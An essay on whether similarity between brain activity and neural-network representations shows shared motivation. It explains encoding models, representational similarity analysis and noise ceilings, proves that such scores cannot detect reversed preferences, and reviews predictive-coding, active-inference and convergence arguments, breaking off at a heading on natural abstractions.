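# What similarity between brains and neural networks shows about shared motivation

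## How brains and networks are compared, and what is meant by motivation

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. Neuroscientists use such networks to predict brain activity. They give a person and a network the same pictures or text, record the activity in both, and check how well the network's activity predicts the person's. The predictions are better than chance in the visual and language areas of human cortex. Some readers conclude from this that if a network and a brain process the world alike, the network may come to want what people want.

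*The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes brain recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute story from *This American Life*. Clinicians at a New York hospital had implanted electrodes in the patients to monitor their seizures. The researchers ran the story's transcript through GPT-2 XL, a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text), and found that the model's activity predicted the patients' brain activity. Whether this result is evidence that GPT-2 XL shares any of the patients' aims, such as their presumable wish for the seizures to stop, depends on what exactly the researchers computed and on what counts as wanting.

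### Encoding models

Most of these comparisons use an encoding model, a regression (usually linear) that predicts the brain's response to a stimulus from a network's activations, the values its units take, for the same stimulus. A layer's representation of a word or picture is the pattern of activations it produces in response, and neuroscientists use the same term for the pattern of activity in a brain area. The podcast study used an encoding model in the usual way.

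1. Both systems get the same stimulus. The patients heard the story, and the network received the transcript.
2. The researchers extract the activations. For each of the 5,000 or so words they took 1,600 numbers from the middle layer of GPT-2 XL. These numbers depend on the preceding words as well as on the word itself. From each electrode they took the strength of the signal between 70 and 200 hertz, an index of local neuronal activity, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after.
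3. They fit a regression, y = Xb + e, separately for each electrode and each time offset. Here y lists the brain responses, one per word; X is a table with a row for each word and a column for each network unit; b holds the 1,600 weights; and e is the error.
4. They test it on data that played no part in the fitting. The weights came from one half of the podcast and had to predict the other half. The researchers correlated predicted with recorded activity across the words of that second half, swapped the halves, and averaged the two correlations.

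With 1,600 weights and only about 2,500 words in each half, an ordinary regression would mostly fit noise in the recording. Zada's team therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps weights small unless larger ones clearly improve the fit. The fourth step also guards against overfitting. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) explain in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* that a model with many features can accurately predict the data used to fit it and still predict new data badly.

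The held-out correlation is called the brain score, and it is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for a useless one. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 that compared language models with brain scans, and 22 of them relied on encoding models.

Those studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Blood oxygen lags neural activity by several seconds, so researchers adjust the procedure by entering several copies of the activations into the regression, each shifted by a different delay and given its own weights. They fit a separate model for each of the roughly 100,000 voxels in a typical scan. The studies report different measures. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) gives the correlation averaged over voxels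 and people. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) gives the share of variance explained on held-out data, which looks smaller because a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to at most 9 per cent of the variance.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues draw a fairly modest conclusion from a good score, which is that the brain area represents some of the same information as the features. The features need not come from a network. Zada and colleagues put four other descriptions of the podcast through the same regression, including a spectrogram (the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands), which did better than GPT-2 XL in early auditory cortex around and after the start of each word. No one takes this result as evidence that a spectrogram has motives, so inferring a motive from a network's score requires a further premise about networks.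 The score also cannot detect some differences between two systems, which is a separate limitation.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the main alternative to encoding models, skips the regression and compares two systems by how similarly they space the same set of stimuli. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps: estimate the activity pattern for each stimulus in a brain region, compute how dissimilar every pair of patterns is (commonly as 1 minus their correlation), and correlate the resulting table of dissimilarities with the table from another system. For example, a brain region might give dissimilarities of 0.2 for dog and wolf, 0.9 for dog and teapot, and 0.8 for wolf and teapot, while a network layer gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Both place dog and wolf closest together but differ on which animal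 is further from the teapot, and the rank correlation between the two tables is 0.5. Real studies use many more stimuli; a set of 92 images gives 4,186 pairs. RSA doesn't require matching voxels to network units, because each system's table refers only to the stimuli, but it loses the voxel-by-voxel detail of an encoding model.

### The noise ceiling

Neither kind of score can be expected to reach 1, because brain recordings are noisy, and the same person's measured responses to the same clip differ from one playing to the next. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* lists causes such as breathing, attention, adaptation and measurement noise. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given this noise. Some researchers estimate it by repeating a stimulus and computing how much of the response recurs. Others measure how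 well one person's activity predicts another's, as *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* does, and divide the raw score by the result, so that a raw correlation of 0.2 under a ceiling of 0.4 becomes 0.5. For RSA, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, compute an upper and a lower estimate of the ceiling. Correlating each person's table of dissimilarities with the group average gives an estimate that is too high, because the average includes that person, and leaving the person out of the average gives one that is too low.

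According to Nili and colleagues, a better model is needed if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and a better experiment is needed if the best one reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is very low. The way the ceiling is estimated also determines what counts as noise, which matters especially for motivation. A listener who grows hungry between two playings of a clip will respond a little differently the second time, and an estimate from repeated stimuli counts that difference as noise. So a network could in principle score at the ceiling without predicting anything about the hunger.

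### Reward, value, preference, goal, motivation

Words for wanting are less precise than words for correlation, and their meanings vary between fields. The most exact definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Here reward is the signal that the learning rule uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates this with a small grid on which a simulated agent gets −1 for each ordinary step, −100 for walking off a cliff and +50 for reaching a target square. Psychologists often use "reward" to mean the object or event itself. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work. Both definitions usually apply to the same events, such as a thirsty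 monkey getting juice, but only the learning signal applies straightforwardly to machines.

Value is an estimate of how much reward or benefit a state, an option or an action will bring. On Jensen's grid, a square from which the agent will take two ordinary steps and then reach the target has a value of −1 − 1 + 50 = 48, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Usually a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Value depends on how the agent acts as well as on the world. For an agent that moves at random, a square beside the cliff has a low value even when the target is close, because that agent often falls.

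A preference is an ordering of options that shows in choice. Someone who takes tea whenever tea and coffee are both on offer, for example, prefers tea. A goal is an outcome that controls an action. An action controlled by a goal can look the same as a habit, and Rolls describes the standard test for telling them apart, called devaluation. An animal learns to do something to get a food, and the experimenter then feeds it that food until it has had enough and gives it another chance to act. If the food was the goal, the animal stops. If the action has become a habit, the animal carries on, because the stimulus now triggers the response regardless of the food's value.

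Motivation is what makes a system choose and pursue some outcomes over others, beyond knowing about them. Rolls defines a motivational state as one in which an animal acts to obtain a reward it anticipates or to avoid a punisher. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* separates a directional side of motivation, towards some things and away from others, from an activating side that shows as vigour and persistence. According to *Event-Related Potentials (ERP) Indices of Motivation during the Effort Expenditure for Reward*, cognitive neuroscientists define motivation as neural representations of expected outcomes that predict decisions about effort. This last definition does not support inferring shared motives from shared representations, because a brain score does not measure whether a representation predicts what a person will work for.

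### Knowing what someone wants, and wanting it

Two systems can hold the same information about value and use it in opposite ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent has an explicit step from value to action, in which it compares the values of the available actions and takes the highest. Without that step, the agent's table of values would still be correct but would not affect its behaviour. A second system could hold a copy of the table and pick the action that leads the agent to the lowest entry, which is roughly what a good opponent does in chess. The agent's use of the table is an example of value that drives choice, because it steers the system's own behaviour. The second system has only represented value, which is information about what someone wants and can serve any purpose.

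Human brains hold the second sort of information too. *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* (Friston and Dolan, 2010) describes an fMRI experiment with a hunting game in which players could catch a rabbit alone for a small reward or cooperate to catch a stag for a large one. The other hunter was a computer, though the players did not know it, and the depth of its strategic reasoning changed from time to time. The researchers used each player's choices to infer what the player believed about that depth. Activity in lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the belief, and activity in medial prefrontal cortex tracked the player's uncertainty about it. The scans therefore picked up a model of another party's strategy. The experiment does not isolate information about the other party's aims, but the theory behind it requires each player to estimate how the other values the possible outcomes.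 A player can make that estimate without caring whether the other hunter gets a reward.

Representing value is useful to a language model because information about what a character in a story wants makes it easier to predict what the character will say next. Finding such information in a network, or finding that it resembles information in a brain, does not show whether it drives any of the network's behavior.

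### The valuation circuitry

Neuroscientists have a fair idea of which brain areas compute the values that drive choice. According to Rolls, orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, computes how rewarding a stimulus is, and anterior cingulate cortex uses that signal to learn which action will obtain it. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, take over once the action has become a habit. Researchers usually add ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which borders on and partly overlaps the orbitofrontal region, and two areas that respond to surprise about reward, the ventral striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and a set of midbrain neurons that release dopamine. This surprise is called the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. In symbols it is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received,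 V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the states before and after, and γ discounts future reward. fMRI responses in the ventral striatum track this error so regularly that Friston and Dolan treat them as a proxy for unexpected reward. Jensen notes that recent findings have challenged the simple view that dopamine signals only this error, and that some theorists now extend the signal to salience and movement.

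The circuitry's responses at the start of life are partly innate. Rolls estimates that there are on the order of 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, such as sweet taste, pain and pleasant touch, each specified by different genes. Other things become rewarding or punishing by association with these. A network trained on text has encountered only descriptions of them.

The valuation circuitry has no sharp boundary, because physiologists have found signals that correlate with value in many parts of the brain. Still, it is mostly separate from the areas the usual brain scores come from. Zada and colleagues, for example, report that their five sets of features predicted brain activity well in early auditory cortex, the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, which serve hearing and language.

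### Base models and post-trained models

A base language model, such as GPT-2 XL, has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model, such as the assistants that people talk to, is a base model trained further towards desired behaviour, for instance on many tasks phrased as instructions or on people's ratings of its answers. When the ratings serve as reward in the sense above, the learning rule strengthens the kinds of answer that people rated highly, so the model has a history of reinforcement that the base model lacks.

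Brain studies use both models trained only to predict text and models that were trained further. López-Cardona and colleagues note that some studies compare a model before and after post-training to see whether the change affects how well it matches brain activity. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* scanned eight Japanese speakers for about three hours each as they chatted with an experimenter, and took its activations from an instruction-tuned GPT model. Scores for that model and for GPT-2 XL come from much the same regression, but only the instruction-tuned model was trained to do more than predict text.

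## What a similarity score can register in principle

Brain scores and RSA scores are both calculated from tables of activity, so we can work out mathematically which differences between two systems will change them. Completely reversing one system's preferences usually won't change either score.

### Reversing a preference

Suppose an agent represents each stimulus as two numbers, one for a neutral feature, such as size, and one for the value the agent puts on the stimulus. The agent always picks the stimulus with the highest value. A second agent works the same way but has the opposite tastes, so the value it puts on each stimulus has the opposite sign.

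| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus A | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Stimulus B | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Stimulus C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Distance A to B | 2 | 2 |
| Distance A to C | √2 | √2 |
| Distance B to C | √2 | √2 |
| Choice | A | B |

For the first agent, the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between A and B is the square root of (0 − 0)² + (1 − (−1))², which is 2. For the second agent, the difference in value is −2, but squaring removes the sign, so the distance is also 2. The sign is lost in the same way for every pair, so adding more stimuli would not reveal the difference between the agents. RSA compares only the two sets of distances, so its score here is a perfect 1, although each agent picks the stimulus that the other likes least.

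The example does depend on the measure of distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the measures and lists the transformations that leave each one unchanged. According to the survey, the usual, correlation-based version of RSA is sensitive to some rotations and reflections, so it could detect a flip in a single unit. But suppose the system encodes value with pairs of units, one more active for things it likes and the other equally more active for things it dislikes. Reversing the preferences then only swaps the activity of the two units in each pair. A correlation between patterns doesn't depend on the order of the units, so the RSA score is 1 again.

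### The same reversal in an encoding model

Encoding models have the same limitation, because a regression can give any unit a negative weight. If a voxel's activity rises with the pleasantness of a word and a network unit's activity rises with its unpleasantness, a weight of −1 lets the regression predict the voxel's activity from the unit's.

The general proof takes a few lines. Let X again hold the network's activations, and let Y hold the brain responses, now with a column for each voxel. Ridge regression picks the weights W that minimise

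‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now take another network whose activations are XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ = I. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects the activation patterns and leaves the distances between them alone. To reverse a value axis, set Q = I − 2uuᵀ, where u is the direction, of length 1, along which the network encodes value.

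1. Give the altered network the weights QᵀW. Its predictions are XQQᵀW = XW, the same as before.
2. The penalty is also the same. ‖QᵀW‖² is the trace of WᵀQQᵀW, which equals the trace of WᵀW, or ‖W‖².
3. So every set of weights for the original network has a counterpart for the altered one with the same error and the same penalty, and the other way round. If W is best for the original, QᵀW is best for the altered network.
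4. On held-out stimuli the altered network predicts X′QQᵀW = X′W, where X′ holds the original network's activations for those stimuli. The predictions match for every voxel, and so does the brain score.

If someone reversed one direction in the middle layer of GPT-2 XL, the layer's brain scores on the podcast recordings would stay the same at every electrode, whatever that direction encoded. The model's behavior would depend on its later layers, which could either undo the reversal or stay unchanged and produce different text. A regression on the middle layer gives the same score in both cases. Some analyses first rescale every unit to the same variance, and the proof then holds exactly for only some choices of Q, including those that flip the sign of individual units.

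### Why the measures work this way

Researchers chose most of these invariances on purpose. The units of a network have no natural order or predetermined match to particular voxels, so a useful measure has to give the same answer when the units are relabelled. Klabunde and colleagues give an intuitive example of two representations that one might call equivalent, R and −R, which differ only in sign. They also point out that a measure that ignores the order of the columns is a poor fit for a network's outputs, where the labels matter, because it could count two classifiers as equivalent even if they assigned 100 per cent probability to different classes.

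Similarity scores roughly reflect the information that a simple readout could extract. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) proves a version of this for several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares tables of similarities after subtracting the average pattern. CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over a large range of tasks. An agent that wants something uses a particular readout of its representation to choose, and an average over possible readouts doesn't show which one that is.

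*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about RSA and CKA, adding that these measures were not designed to show that two systems share a mechanism. It cites experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025) in which the model that scored highest on measures based on linear readouts was often not the one that had generated the data.

### Differences in a small part of the activity

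The two agents above had exactly opposite tastes. If their tastes were instead unrelated, the RSA score would be lower, but often by very little.

Suppose two systems each encode stimuli along 100 independent dimensions of equal variance. Ninety-nine of the dimensions are the same in both systems. The hundredth is value, which the two systems encode in unrelated ways. The squared distance between two stimuli is a sum of 100 terms, one for each dimension. Let c be the variance of each term across pairs of stimuli. Each system's squared distances have a variance of 100c, and because the systems have 99 terms in common, the covariance of their squared distances is 99c. The correlation between their squared distances is therefore 99c/100c, or 0.99.

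A system with the opposite values would therefore score higher than one with unrelated values (1 versus 0.99), even though it would disagree with the original about every pair of options rather than half of them. Noise makes the gap even harder to detect, since a noise ceiling of 0.4 would reduce the scores to about 0.400 and 0.396.

Simulations suggest that the problem extends beyond this simple case. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted synthetic data step by step to raise its similarity to neural recordings. The synthetic data first matched the recordings along the direction in which they varied most. It matched low-variance directions later, and much later for CKA than for angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of patterns to fit the other and measures the remaining angle. Data with a high score did not necessarily encode the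 information needed for the task in the way the neurons did. This was a particular problem for CKA, but it also affected some versions of regularised regression tested on held-out data. The paper found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets.

### High scores from different features

Two systems can also get a high score while basing their decisions on different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to sort pictures into ten categories. One copy learned from ordinary pictures. For another, they added to each picture a single coloured pixel whose location gave away the category. They chose the ten locations so that categories the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together.

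The network trained with the pixels learned to use them and little else. It classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was there and did no better than chance when it wasn't. The ordinary network performed equally well with or without the pixel. Yet on pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between these two networks was close to the score between two ordinarily trained networks. When the researchers placed the pixels in locations unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, the score was much lower.

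Dujmović and colleagues then ran the same kind of experiment with recordings from inferior temporal cortex, an area that primates use to recognise objects. Networks that relied entirely on a small patch matched a macaque's responses as closely as networks trained on natural images did. For the human recordings, they positioned the pixels without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and far from those for inanimate ones, and within the animate group they clustered the pixels for faces separately from those for bodies. This arrangement was enough to match the score of a network trained on natural images. They think confounds of this sort are plausible in popular datasets, but their experiments don't establish whether any published score depends on one.

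What a system is motivated to pursue depends on the features that control its choices. An agent that pursues people's health and one that pursues their reports of good health might represent a set of patients very similarly as long as the reports are accurate. A high similarity score on those patients wouldn't show what either agent would do if the reports were false.

### The same values with different representations

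A low score is no better as evidence of different aims. If we double the first number for the first agent in the table, C becomes (2, 0). The agent still chooses by the second number, so its choices stay the same. The distance from A to B is still 2, but the distances from C to the others are now √5, or about 2.24. A and B were the furthest apart and are now the closest pair. The correlation between the old and new distances is −1, the lowest possible score, even though both agents make the same choices. Using only three stimuli makes this an extreme case, but it illustrates a general result.

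In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, for which they could describe every optimal solution exactly. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second turns this into the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden representation but not the output, because M⁻¹ cancels M. If the output is the value of an option, the original and altered networks assign the same value to every option, but their hidden layers may look nothing alike. To show how much hidden representations can vary among optimal solutions, the researchers picked a solution in which the items' hidden representations, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant.

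They did much the same with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 digits resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

Braun and colleagues also tested how this freedom affects the usual scores. They let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and used linear regression to predict one hidden layer from another. Networks that computed the same function predicted each other slightly better on average than networks that computed different functions. It mattered much more whether the hidden layers also carried information irrelevant to the task. Layers with this extra information predicted other layers well, even in networks with a different function, while layers without it were poor predictors of those that had it. RSA scores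 involving the networks with extra information rose and fell unpredictably during the drift.

The problem also appears in networks trained in the ordinary way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to compute either simple linear features or harder ones, such as whether a sum is odd or even. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than each did to a network computing only the simple features. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA falls towards zero for some pairs of networks with the same function.

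A partial reply to all this is that real systems may not use the full range of solutions. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to small random changes in the weights pushed a network towards a representation that the task determines, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs did not. Robustness to weight changes is presumably useful in a brain, where the strength of synapses fluctuates, and it may explain why brains and networks often end up with similar representations. Under this constraint each task has a single table of similarities, and RSA compares functions reliably, provided that both systems are under the same version of the constraint. *Contravariance Theory* adds that networks that are aligned in its technical sense get a perfect or nearly perfect CKA score after a correction for unequal scaling and redundant features.

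However, the constraint doesn't solve the problem of reversed preferences. In Braun and colleagues' formulas, the similarity table depends on the task only through S and V in the decomposition USVᵀ of the best linear map from inputs to targets. Multiplying every target by −1 turns U into −U and leaves S and V unchanged. So a network trained to give each option a certain value and a network trained to give it the opposite value have identical similarity tables, even in the case where RSA is most reliable.

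Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Suppose two networks with linear output layers start with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights, and are trained with squared error to predict opposite values. At every training step, their errors have opposite signs, and so do the output weights that carry those errors back to the hidden layers. The two minus signs cancel, so the hidden layers stay identical. This result depends on both networks training on the same examples. Agents that choose their own experiences would soon encounter different examples, because one would seek out what the other avoided, and their representations would probably diverge.

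### Choosing the stimuli and the brain region

Defenders of these measures can fairly object that the 0.99 in the variance example came from an arbitrary choice of numbers. Researchers choose the stimuli and the brain region, and both choices affect how much of the recorded activity concerns value. If value had ten times the variance of each other dimension across the stimuli, the expected correlation would be 99/(99 + 10²), or about 0.50. In a region that encoded only ten dimensions, one of them value, it would be 0.9 even with equal variances. On this view, a brain score from the valuation circuitry, with stimuli that people care about, is better evidence about shared values than a score from visual cortex.

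The choice of stimuli can make a large difference to a similarity score. Dujmović and colleagues constructed two artificial systems, one that spaced stimuli by the straight-line distance between their features and one that used the angle between them. On a simulated set of birds and bicycles, the two distances were closely related and the systems had highly correlated representations. On dogs and aeroplanes, the distances diverged and the correlation was low. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes a measure that restricts the comparison to the dimensions that matter for a decision. In a simple simulation, RSA soon levelled off because similarity on irrelevant dimensions outweighed similarity on the relevant ones, while the restricted measure did not have this problem.

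These choices help most with systems whose values are unrelated. They don't help detect a reversal, since the proofs above hold for any set of stimuli and any region. The sign has to come from other evidence, such as what each system chooses.

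## Theoretical arguments from shared prediction and shared concepts to shared goals

A similarity score can't show whether two systems have the same values or opposite ones, so anyone who expects brain-like networks to have human-like goals needs another reason. Some argue that brains and language models learn from the same kind of error. Others argue that capable systems tend to form the same concepts, and that human values may be among them.

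### The shared-objective argument

According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Language models are trained similarly. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The argument for shared goals is that if both systems minimise prediction error, they share an objective and should end up wanting similar things.

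The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, considers learning in brains and in language models very close, though not identical. He doesn't conclude that the two have the same goals. He argues, against people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors, that the process that shapes a system is different from what the system does afterwards. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about sex, and a monk can choose celibacy.

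The shared-objective argument depends on the assumption that a system adopts as its goal whatever its training minimised. That assumption conflates four things, which are easier to tell apart in the example of a language model completing a blackmail letter.

- The training objective is a low loss on the next token. It is the same for the blackmail letter as for a shopping list.
- What the trained system computes may include a guess about who the writer is and how much money he will demand. The computation needn't look anything like the objective. Alexander describes how researchers at Anthropic studied the way its model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and rotates such helices to compare one number with another.
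- The system's own goals, if it has any, are the outcomes that control its choices.
- The goals of the people whose text it predicts are those of the blackmailer, who wants money, and of the victim, who wants to keep it and whose reply the model may have to predict next.

A model that accurately predicts letters from two people with conflicting goals has to represent what each person wants, but it can't pursue both goals. So brains and language models could have exactly the same training objective and different goals.

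The phrase "prediction error" can also mean either an error in predicting sensory input or an error in predicting reward. A base model's training involves no reward. People learn from sensory errors and from reward, so even on the predictive coding account, people and base models share only part of their training. Researchers also dispute whether prediction explains the brain scores, as the next section discusses.

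### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, could rescue the argument because it treats goals as a kind of prediction. According to the theory, an organism acts and learns to keep its surprise low. Surprise is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of an observation o under the organism's own model of the world. Strictly, the organism minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and is easier to compute. It can do this by revising its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes. If someone's model strongly predicts a body temperature of 37°C, being cold produces high surprise, and putting on a coat reduces it. In this theory, wanting to be warm is predicting warmth and acting to make the prediction come true.

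Critics answered with the dark-room objection. If organisms minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected ever happens in it. In a published conversation with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark in 2012, Friston replied that surprise depends on the creature's model. An animal that expects to eat, explore and meet other animals would find a permanent stay in a dark room very surprising. Later versions of the theory score each plan π by its expected free energy:

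G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[information gain]

The expectations average over the observations the plan would bring. C is the agent's preferences, expressed as a probability distribution over observations. The information gain is how much the agent would learn about the world. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G.

Suppose a thirsty agent can stay in a dark room, where it will certainly remain thirsty, or walk to a tap that works nine times out of ten. It has nothing to learn from either plan. Its preferences give a probability of 0.99 to having drunk and 0.01 to still being thirsty. Staying has a G of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Walking has a G of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.6, or about 0.47, so the agent walks, even though the room is more predictable. If the two preferences are swapped, staying has a G of 0.01 and walking has a G of about 4.1, so the agent stays. The two agents predict the results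 of each plan equally well.

I think Friston's reply works against the objection, but it

 moves all of the motivation into C. Two agents can share the objective of minimising free energy, and share a model of the world, while having opposite preferences. A theorist who chooses C after seeing the behaviour can also fit almost any behaviour, so active inference supports a claim about shared goals only if some independent measurement fixes C.

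Pretraining a language model involves no plans and no C, the term for preferred observations in active inference. The average loss equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the text's true probabilities. Only the divergence depends on the model. Because the training text is fixed, the model can't reduce its loss by steering towards text that is easy to predict, whereas an animal could make its sensations easier to predict by entering a dark room. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the trained model's predictions become actions when it generates text. A model that confidently predicts a polite reply will produce one. But those predictions are about a particular speaker, and the speaker changes with the prompt.

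### Predicting an agent and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person is a different task from being one. He gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a predictor has to factorise the product. Similarly, a person can make up a nonsense word without effort, while a predictor has to work out which word that person will choose. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, mistakes included. Her performance doesn't show that she makes the same mistakes. One could say the same about motives, since an actress can play a miser well without caring about money.

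One reviewer of the post objects that its title is about the trained model while its argument is about the training task. The most efficient way to predict people might be to run something a lot like a person, but the difficulty of the task doesn't show whether a network does that.

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus gave the main rival description, that a model trained on prediction is a simulator. Repeatedly sampling a token from the model's predictions and adding it to the text simulates a process that follows the statistics the model has learned, much as a physics program simulates a falling stone. The characters in the generated text may have goals, but the simulator will simulate an honest character or a liar, depending on the prompt.

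Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who has a mind of her own behind the role, while janus compares it to a simulator, which is closer to a set of physical laws. In both descriptions, the goals the model expresses belong to the character, so training on human text wouldn't by itself give the model the writers' goals.

This gap narrows when the model consistently plays the same character. Post-training makes a model answer as one assistant in most conversations, and developers can give that assistant tools for sending email or running code. If it reliably acts like someone who wants to help, even when helping requires giving something up or the prompt discourages it, it meets the definition of motivation used here, wherever the character came from. Whether models do this is an empirical question. Some of the evidence comes from direct tests of language models, such as findings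 that emotion concepts affect a model's choices.

### Convergence on the same representation

The argument from shared concepts doesn't depend on a shared objective. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more benchmark tasks represented pictures more similarly to each other. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. They measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours, which is the share of an item's k closest neighbours that two networks have in common.

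Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world made of discrete events, in which each picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. One kind of network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, its best representation f satisfies

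⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The left side is the inner product of the two representations, and the logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If lightning occurs in 1 per cent of time windows, thunder in 1 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent, their pointwise mutual information is ln(0.005/0.0001), or about 3.9. For unrelated events it is 0. Pictures and sentences are different labels for the same events in this world, so a network trained on either one learns the same table of similarities.

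The formula contains only frequencies. A doctor and a poisoner who both know that arsenic and sickness occur together have the same entry for that pair, and no term represents which of them wants the sickness to happen. So even if the hypothesis were exactly right, it would be a claim about knowledge, not goals.

The argument for shared concepts may also be least reliable for values, the concepts that matter most here, because most values are abstract. Huh and colleagues concede that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture, and that their proof fails when two kinds of data carry different information.

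The measured convergence is also modest. The match between language and vision models reached 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours per item, the two models would share fewer than two on average. Unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) with k neighbours and n items, or 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 items, so the match is well above chance but far from complete.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size inflates some of these scores. CKA, for example, is not 0 for unrelated networks when the number of stimuli is limited. Its numerator has an expected value of d₁d₂/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of units and n is the number of stimuli. For networks with independent, equally variable units and as many units as stimuli, CKA is about 0.5 by chance. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers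 usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of getting a high score by luck.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the stimuli in one network, so that they no longer matched those in the other, and recomputed the score each time. They counted a real score only if it exceeded a level that shuffled data rarely reached, and they applied the same procedure to the choice of the best layer. After the correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between neighbours.

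In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that survive the correction differ from the others in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

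Other work bears more directly on goals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation, and that a stronger hypothesis would need to address how a system uses its representations in tasks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that researchers have barely tested that hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions, which an agent must predict in order to choose.

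López-Cardona and colleagues extended the hypothesis to brains. If networks and brains both approach the same model of reality, larger and more broadly trained networks should match brains better. They judge that recent fMRI studies support this on the whole, though some found no benefit from size or instruction tuning.

### Natural abstractions and alignment by default

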